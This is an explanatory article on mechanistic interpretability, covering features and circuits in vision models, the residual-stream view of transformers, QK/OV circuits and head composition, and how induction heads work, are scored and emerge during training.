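# Circuits, Induction Heads and the Classification of Components in Neural Networks

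## What the programme sets out to do, and how a transformer is taken apart

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from data. Engineers choose the arrangement of these operations, called the architecture, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. The largest language models, which predict the next piece of a text, have hundreds of billions of weights or more, none of them labelled with its function. Researchers in the field treat the weights as an unknown program and try to recover the algorithm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe the most ambitious version of this aim as a complete specification of the network's computation,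 perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, spells out the comparison with software. The weights correspond to a compiled binary and the architecture to the processor that runs it. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, correspond to the program's memory. Someone who reverse-engineers a binary has to decide how the memory divides into variables and what each variable stands for, because the instructions can't be understood until then. Similarly, a weight can't be understood without knowing what the two units it connects represent.

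Many other methods explain one output at a time. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels of a photograph that most affected the label a classifier gave it. The map describes the network's behaviour only on inputs close to that photograph, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so no collection of maps will cover them all. The weights, however, are a finite description of the network's behaviour on every input. Olah therefore hopes to understand networks by studying their weights, though he expects this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated computer program.

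Starting from small parts also guards against a mistake described in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). Suppose a researcher expects an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector, and looks for it by training a simple classifier (a probe) on the activations of some layer. The probe may succeed in a layer that has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, because together those predict a dog head very well. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network has already built a dog-head detector by that layer.

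### Features, circuits and universality

The programme took shape in March 2020, with an essay from a group at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had studied the individual neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They put forward three claims, all of which they labelled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a linear combination of the neurons in one layer; a single neuron is the simplest case.
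2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

The group added to the first two claims that people can rigorously study and understand these features and circuits. They modelled their claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The group thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong.

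Their best-supported feature is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at one orientation. Such neurons come in families that together cover every orientation. The group gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to excite one of them contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. As such a photograph is rotated, the neuron gradually stops responding and the next one in the family starts. For the most demanding argument, the group set the weights of a replacement by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

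The circuit for cars is simpler. A neuron in a middle layer responds to cars by combining wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view with window detectors at the top. This explanation is small enough to be falsified, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. But, as the group acknowledged, a statement about one circuit covers very little of what the whole model does.

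How far findings from one model apply to others depends on the third claim, universality, for which the group had only anecdotal evidence at the time. If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would compile once and whose entries they would find in model after model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The group compared this to a biology in which every species had its own organelles and proteins, so that nobody could study cells in general.

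In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues sorted the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families such as colour-contrast detectors, line detectors and curves. They compared this to Mendeleev's periodic table, which ordered the elements before any theory explained the order. They described the families as ad hoc, said they had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons, and asked whether the groups were real clusters or just convenient for human readers. *Zoom In* also proposed cataloguing motifs, which are patterns of connection that recur in many circuits. In one motif, "unioning over cases", the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then joins them in a neuron that responds to both.

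Researchers have not settled on an exact definition of "feature". The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, but under that definition any mixture of features is also a feature, and Olah wanted a definition that distinguished a car detector from a "car and cat" detector. Requiring a feature to be a property that a person can articulate solves this problem but excludes features that humans do not understand. A third proposal defines features as whatever the network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. In practice, most researchers use the word to mean a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction.

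### The transformer as a running sum

Current language models are transformers, which contain attention heads, a component that InceptionV1 lacks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrote the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that is slow to run but easier to analyse. Later papers have largely kept its vocabulary.

A text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, and this vector starts off the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer of the model then has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a bank of neurons that works on each position separately.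 Every head and every MLP layer reads the stream, computes a vector and adds it to the stream. At the end an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token. For the token $t_i$ at position $i$:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = W_E t_i + \sum_{\text{heads } h} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs } m} m(x)_i, \qquad \text{logits}_i = W_U\, x_i^{\text{final}}$$

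The formula omits biases, positional information and layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies each time a component reads the stream.

Because the last step is linear, multiplying $W_U$ by any single term of the sum shows how much that component raised or lowered each logit. The first term gives $W_U W_E$, a direct path from the current token to the prediction. This path can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

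*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) studies a model small enough to follow by hand. The task simplifies a sentence-completion problem in which John and Mary visit a shop together, John hands somebody a drink, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. In the simplified version, the model receives two names and a repeat of one of them, and has to produce the other. A one-layer model with one attention head gives each name a probability of about one half, while a one-layer model with two heads is always right. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, correct plus incorrect. The second head's output points mostly along their difference, correct minus incorrect, with a small component along the sum. When the model adds the two outputs, the incorrect name roughly cancels.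 The task has only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contains all of them, so the experiment shows what two heads can express but does not test generalisation.

Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing and everything that passes between layers must go through it. A head usually works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write to separate subspaces and never interact. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Pavlick and co-authors (2024) found that earlier layers in trained language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces from which later layers read them. In GPT-2, moving through one three-dimensional subspace indexes the items of a list by position.

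The residual stream still has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to it. The stream also has no natural axes, because one could rotate it, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Looking at its coordinates one by one is therefore pointless, and researchers have to find the meaningful directions by other means.

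### Inside one attention head

A head at position $i$ has to settle which earlier positions to take information from, and what to take. The usual description has four matrices. The head multiplies the stream at position $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value, averages the values using those weights, and multiplies the result by $W_O$ before adding it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the matrices matter only in pairs. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the whole head comes down to two lines:

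$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The first line is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second contains the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. In a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, both combined matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so a head can read from and write to only small subspaces of the residual stream.

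Researchers can study the two halves separately because $W_{QK}$ is used only to compute the weights $A_{ij}$, and $W_{OV}$ plays no part in computing them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model without MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so one can trace each contribution by multiplying matrices.

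In a one-layer model, one can also express both halves in terms of the vocabulary. The matrix $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ gives a score for every pair of attending and attended tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of every attended token on every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so a fully explicit description may still be far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

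Because a head's QK and OV circuits are separate, such models make a particular kind of error. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's effect does not depend on which word attended to "keep", so the same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights of their one-layer models.

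The separation has limits. Softmax is not linear, so an attention score is a sum of separate parts only before that step. A 2025 method from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread breaks down each score before softmax into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. MLP layers are a bigger obstacle because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the nonlinear function in their neurons prevents the weight matrices on either side of it from being multiplied into one.

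Even the choice of the attention head as the unit of analysis is open to question. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) reports on transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The task fixed only the heads' total contribution. Some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and some contributed to several factors.

### How one head uses the output of another

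In the first layer, $x_i$ holds little more than the token itself. From the second layer on, it also holds whatever earlier heads have written, which a later head can read through any of its three input matrices. Elhage and colleagues name each case after the matrix used. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) expands the attention formula for an earlier head $h$ and a later head $h'$, and obtains a matrix product for each case.

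In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and so changes what the later head attends to. The matrix product for this composition is $W_{QK}^{h'\top} W_{OV}^{h}$. For example, an earlier head finds a previous occurrence of the current token and writes its position to the residual stream, and the later head uses that position to direct its attention. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a mechanism of this type. It only works if the model keeps positional information in the stream.

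In K-composition, an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's key through the product $W_{QK}^{h'} W_{OV}^{h}$ and changes which positions match a given query. If the earlier head has written the identity of the preceding token at every position, the later head can attend to positions that follow a particular token. Induction heads, the best-known circuit in language models, usually depend on K-composition.

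V-composition affects the later head's value through the product $W_{OV}^{h'} W_{OV}^{h}$, so it changes what that head moves but not where it attends. Two heads that each attend to the previous token can together carry information forward two positions. Such a pair behaves like an additional head, called a "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a virtual head could, for example, attend to the subject of the previous clause.

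The same products give a rough measure of how strongly two heads are connected. Elhage and colleagues divide the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of the two matrices, then subtract the value expected for random matrices. Their diagram of these scores for a two-layer model first seemed to show only K-composition from a single first-layer head. They later traced an error in the diagram to a bug in their software, and the corrected version shows somewhat more composition. A high score shows only that one head's weights are set up to read what another writes. Finding out how much the model relies on the connection when it processes real text requires an intervention.

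### Ablation, polysemanticity and superposition

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes a component's contribution and checks how the model's predictions change. The researcher can replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If performance on a task drops, the task depended on the component. If not, the component may still matter, because another head may perform the same function. Elhage and colleagues used a variant of ablation to test how much virtual heads mattered in their two-layer model. They held all attention patterns fixed and removed only the paths that run through two heads in succession. The model's predictions got only slightly worse, but the researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

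A component is polysemantic if it has several apparently unrelated functions. The standard example, from *Zoom In*, is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether a subtler common property might explain all three and concluded that none did. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

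One possible explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against treating the two words as synonyms, since polysemanticity is something researchers observe and superposition is a proposed explanation for it. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. If a model assigns features to nearly perpendicular directions, each active feature also registers faintly as several others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this interference, and argue that it does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features then seldom clash. InceptionV1 seems to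 use superposition for its car detector. One layer has a neuron devoted to cars, and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a picture.

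## The induction circuit, step by step

An induction head completes patterns that have already occurred in a text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. The rule is the same whatever A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, induction heads helped it predict the later pieces of names such as "Dursley", which is split into several tokens.

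The head can't do this alone. It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two are connected by K-composition.

### Tags, matches and copies

At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before, and its OV circuit writes the identity of the token there into the current position's residual stream. The stream then holds the position's own token and, in a separate subspace, the token that came before it.

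The induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the tags, so a position gets a high attention score when the token before it equals the current token. The token at the position itself does not affect the score. The OV circuit reads the token at the attended position and raises that token's logit.

The score is a product of matrices. Let $t_i$ be the vector that has a one in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If the previous-token head attends only to the position before, the part of the attention score that comes from the tags is

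$$\text{score}_{ij} = t_i^{\top}\, M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

The matrix $M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For induction, its diagonal entries have to be large and the others small, so that each token matches itself and nothing else.

Take the sequence A B C A, and suppose a match scores 8 and everything else scores 0. The model is at position 4, so the query is A.

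| Position | Token | Tag | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | B | A | 8 | 0.9990 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.0003 |

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Since $e^8 \approx 2981$ and $e^0 = 1$, position 2 gets a weight of $2981/(2981+3) \approx 0.999$. Suppose also that the OV circuit adds 10 to a token's logit when the head attends to that token with full weight. B's logit then rises by 9.99, A's by 0.007 and C's by 0.003, and the model predicts B unless other components strongly favour another token.

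A score of 8 would be too low in a long text. With 999 non-matching positions instead of three, the weight on B drops to about 0.75, and the match needs a score of about 14 to bring the weight back to 0.999. Attention weights always add up to one, so the head must attend somewhere even when nothing matches. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text, where the value vector is small, so they write almost nothing.

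The weights of trained models fit this account. If $M$ matches tokens with themselves and the OV circuit copies them, both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In a two-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found every induction head at the positive extreme for both matrices. They had identified these heads by their strong composition with the previous-token head, which doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the test could have failed. The heads also attended to the correct positions in random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

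*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. Scherlis replaced heads' attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

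An induction head can also use Q-composition, taking the position of the previous A and shifting it forward by one to find B. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 uses this method too.

### Why one layer is not enough

A head computes the attention score between two positions from what the residual stream holds at those positions. In the first layer, this is just the two tokens and perhaps their positions. But an induction head's score must depend on a third token, the one just before the attended position, and a one-layer model has no earlier head to copy that token to the attended position.

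One-layer models therefore copy more crudely. Their heads attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in the training data and raise the logits of those tokens, regardless of what followed the current token earlier in the context. Elhage and colleagues found one special case that resembles induction. Tokenisers often treat " Ralph" with a leading space as a single token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and promote "alph". This works in one layer because " Ralph" contains both the part to match and the part to predict.

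The argument from attention scores leaves a loophole. A one-layer model could use attention to gather a summary of the whole context, and leave it to the function that produces the output to work out the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, showed what this would cost. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension, $p$ the bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. They proved that a one-layer transformer that solves the task must satisfy

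$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

meaning that its size has to grow at least in proportion to the input. With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, with precision that grows only as $\log n$.

The proof uses a communication game. Alice has $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them. Alice doesn't know which one and can send only one message, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. The proof encodes this game as a sequence in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. Bob's symbols are all 0 except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the sequence ends with another question mark. The correct induction output at the end is therefore the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer model, each head's output is a weighted average over positions, so Alice can condense her half of the average into one vector and one number per head, which takes on the order of $hmp$ bits. Bob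 can then finish the calculation himself. If the model solves the task, $hmp$ must therefore be at least proportional to $k$, and so to the sequence length, which is $2k+1$.

The theorem describes how the required size grows, but it only weakly constrains models of ordinary size. Anthropic's small test models had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution. The missing tag better explains why trained one-layer models of this size have no induction heads.

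### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

Reading the circuit off the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. An induction head must have two properties:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

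They chose random tokens to exclude heads that merely attend to words likely to come next. In the simplest version of the prefix-matching score, a sequence of $L$ random tokens appears twice, and the score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the successor of its counterpart in the first:

$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues averaged the score over ten examples, each made of a start token followed by a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times.

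For the copying score, they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its effect on every logit, subtracted the mean and kept only the increases. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase over the tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Another version uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the full OV circuit $W_U W_{OV} W_E$:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

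The eigenvalue version equals 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive. It agrees well with the other version in small attention-only models, but it is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

Both scores vary continuously, so any cut-off is a choice. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used only prefix matching, on the grounds that less relevant heads also tend to copy. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied the test to SpiritLM, which processes both speech and text tokens. High-scoring heads were distributed similarly across the model whether the random tokens were speech, text or a mixture, although the strength of the scores varied.

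### Two definitions, and what each one supports

The term "induction head" has a mechanistic definition, from two-layer attention-only models, and a behavioural one, based on scores. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post informed by six months of research at Redwood, describes how people confuse the two. They introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit, cite evidence about high-scoring heads in large models, and then conclude that researchers know how those heads work. Theorists also use the term in a third way. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, treats "induction heads" as a task for a whole model to compute.

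Showing that a head meets the mechanistic definition requires tracing its circuit. The trace identifies the earlier head it depends on and lets researchers predict the effect of editing either head. However, the simple circuit is incomplete even in two-layer models. Redwood researchers tested it with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant, and found that the heads use many more paths than the circuit includes.

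A high score in a large model supports the narrower claim that, on repeated random tokens, the head attends to the right successor and promotes it. This makes the head a good candidate for a role in how the model uses context. The score doesn't show that a previous-token head supplies the tags, or that induction is the head's main function on ordinary text. Repeated random sequences have no other structure to exploit, so a head that does something more elaborate on real text may show only induction on these sequences.

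Olsson and colleagues found heads of this kind in their own models. When a text repeats a sentence in several languages, one high-scoring head attends from a word to the counterpart of the next word in the earlier translations. Another, at layer 26 of a 40-layer model, tracks templates. The researchers gave the model lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a colon and a number for its pattern. From the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. Over a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions.

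Heads with similar scores can also do different things. In GPT-2 small, four heads that rank in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying help complete the sentence about John and Mary. Two pass information to later heads that steer attention, while the other two attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The scores also miss some heads. In a comment under the post, its writer reported heads in GPT-2 small that depend strongly on distant context but score low on induction. Nobody had yet worked out what they did.

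### Matching by sound and meaning

Olsson and colleagues (2022) could not reverse-engineer the more abstract heads in models with MLP layers. They guessed that these heads run the same algorithm on representations more abstract than tokens, completing A\* B\* … A with B, where the starred tokens only resemble the unstarred ones. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. HeadVis is a tool for browsing a head's attention patterns and breaking them down into contributions from learned features.

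The traced head appears to match rhymes. In one poem it attends from the end of "gleam", a word that has not occurred before, to the line break after "dream". The largest single contribution to the attention score comes from a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a key-side feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The key still records what came before, but it records a sound instead of a particular token. The OV circuit reads a line break and promotes a line break, just as it would in a literal induction head, so only the QK circuit's matching is inexact.

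Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of different lists. They traced the feature-level mechanism in a single poem, so it may not describe everything the poetry head does, and they did not trace the other kinds of match in this way. Translation may also need inexact copying, because the output word differs from the attended word.

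The arithmetic of attention suggests how one head could do both literal and inexact matching. Suppose an exact match scores 8 and a near match scores 5. If both appear alongside three unrelated positions, the exact match gets 95% of the attention and the near match gets 5%. Without the exact match, the near match gets 98%. Such a head would behave like a literal induction head on repeated random tokens and match more flexibly elsewhere.

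Luger and colleagues located induction heads with a prefix-matching score computed on ordinary text. Heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. But the score counts only exact token matches, so it does not measure looser matching.

### Copying whole words

A word often spans several tokens, and a head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to tasks such as translation, where the number of tokens changes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input.

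Feucht and colleagues used a prompt containing a random sequence followed by a name or term of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the sequence and the first token of the word. In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half with other tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. They took a head's output just before the second "w" in the intact prompt and inserted it at the same position in the corrupted one. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the head had apparently carried information about more than the next token. The concept-copying score is the average effect over 1,024 such terms. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens instead and measured the effect on the very next one.

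In the four models tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters, few heads ranked high on both scores. When a model was about to repeat "windowpane", token-level heads attended to the word's first token, "window", while concept-level heads attended to its last token, "ane", where models tend to gather a word's meaning. Some heads attended to both tokens.

Ablation gave clearer evidence of two routes. The models received a list of ten words and had to continue a parallel list of copies, translations, synonyms or antonyms. Without its top concept-level heads, Llama-2-7b lost accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense tokens. Removing its top token-level heads instead left it unable to copy nonsense tokens but still able to do the other tasks. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since both routes can do this. The two other recent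 models behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9b was less clear.

With 32 token-level heads removed, the models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to repeat. Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a one-line list comprehension with the same meaning.

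Feucht and colleagues also tested what the concept-level heads output. They took these heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads carried the meaning, while the output language was determined elsewhere in the model. A score based on attention to the next random token can easily miss such heads, because random sequences contain few whole words to copy.

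### When a token has had several continuations

The worked example had only one earlier A. In real text a word such as "the" has many successors, and the basic circuit averages over them. After A B A C A B A, the positions tagged A hold B, C and B. The three positions match equally well, so each gets a third of the attention, and the head promotes B twice as strongly as C. Researchers call a head that works this way a statistical induction head.

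Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, analysed such heads in two-layer transformers. They trained the models on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They then built a simplified transformer and found that two numbers governed its behaviour:

$$A^{(1)}_{jk} \propto \exp\big(\delta\,[k = j-1]\big), \qquad A^{(2)}_{ij} \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{k<j} A^{(1)}_{jk}\,[s_k = s_i]\Big)$$

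Here $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, and a square bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The number $\delta$ controls how sharply the first layer attends to the previous position, and so how cleanly each tag records the previous state. Gibson and colleagues describe the tag as the contents of a "buffer" subspace. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the second layer attends to positions with a matching tag, and corresponds to the match score of 8 in the worked example. As both numbers grow, the output approaches the observed frequencies of the states that followed the current one, which are the best available prediction for a chain the model has never seen.

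In the full transformers, the second layer's queries, keys and values received their input mainly through the first MLP layer. The minimal two-head circuit has no MLP layer, so the full transformers implemented the same algorithm by a different path.

Averaging is a poor strategy when earlier context determines which continuation is right. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from shuffled blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders. The token c might come before a in one block and before b in another. To predict the token after c, a head has to attend to successors of c from the right kind of block.

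Some induction heads in the Qwen2.5 models learned to do this as the sequence went on, with no change to the weights. These adaptive heads were in later layers, while heads in earlier layers attended to all successors indiscriminately. When Saanum and colleagues ablated all the induction heads, performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and became much worse in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

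A similar choice arises in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentioned the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and ended with a visitor who had seen the Alamo and realised how much they liked "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head attended to both about equally. The pattern held on average over 32 prompts. These prompts are weaker evidence of learning from the context than the artificial sequences are, because the model might have learned the Alamo's location in training.

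The adaptive heads seem to depend on earlier heads that carry information about a token's recent context. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum and colleagues ablated one such head, which always attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right kind of block. Under the two-head circuit, it should have had trouble finding successors at all. Other previous-token heads may have supplied the basic tags, though the experiment did not identify them. Saanum and colleagues concluded that chains of previous-token heads pass context forward one step at a time, which would let an induction head match several preceding tokens.

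## How induction heads form, and what they contribute to in-context learning

A network starts training with random weights and no induction circuit. In the language models that researchers have followed through training, the circuit appears within a short stretch early on, at about the same time as the models get much better at using earlier text. Based on this coincidence, Olsson and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Later work has explained a good deal about when and why the heads form. It has also separated two abilities that are both called in-context learning, and induction heads matter far more to one than the other.

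### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a model makes use of context, its loss should be lower late in a text than near the beginning. They therefore compared the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th:

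$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{50} - \mathcal{L}_{500}$$

They tracked this token-loss difference in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, it rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average.

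Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window. The training loss also had a bump there, the only point in the run where its decline did not steadily slow. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, had no bump and never gained much from context. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. No scheduled change in the training settings seemed to coincide with it, and small models trained on a different dataset went through it too.

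The models' predictions changed as expected from induction. In the opening paragraph of the Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The researchers were puzzled to find that, after the phase change, $\Delta$ was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. The large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that all the models improve by similar amounts. $\Delta$ must therefore leave out much of what large models do with a prompt.

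### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments for their hypothesis and rated the strength of each for three classes of model. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the improvement appear together | medium | medium | medium |
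| Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium | medium | weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | – |
| Some induction heads also do abstract matching | – | – | plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | – | – | analogy only |

The change to the architecture was small. Olsson and colleagues built in the tag that a previous-token head normally supplies, by letting every head blend the key at position $j$ with the key before it, in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1 that the head learns:

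$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

With these "smeared keys", one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the circuit is the minimum a transformer needs for the jump in $\Delta$. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms that only larger models have the capacity for, which the researchers considered the most serious alternative. A large model has many more heads, and other kinds of composition between them might form during the same period of training.

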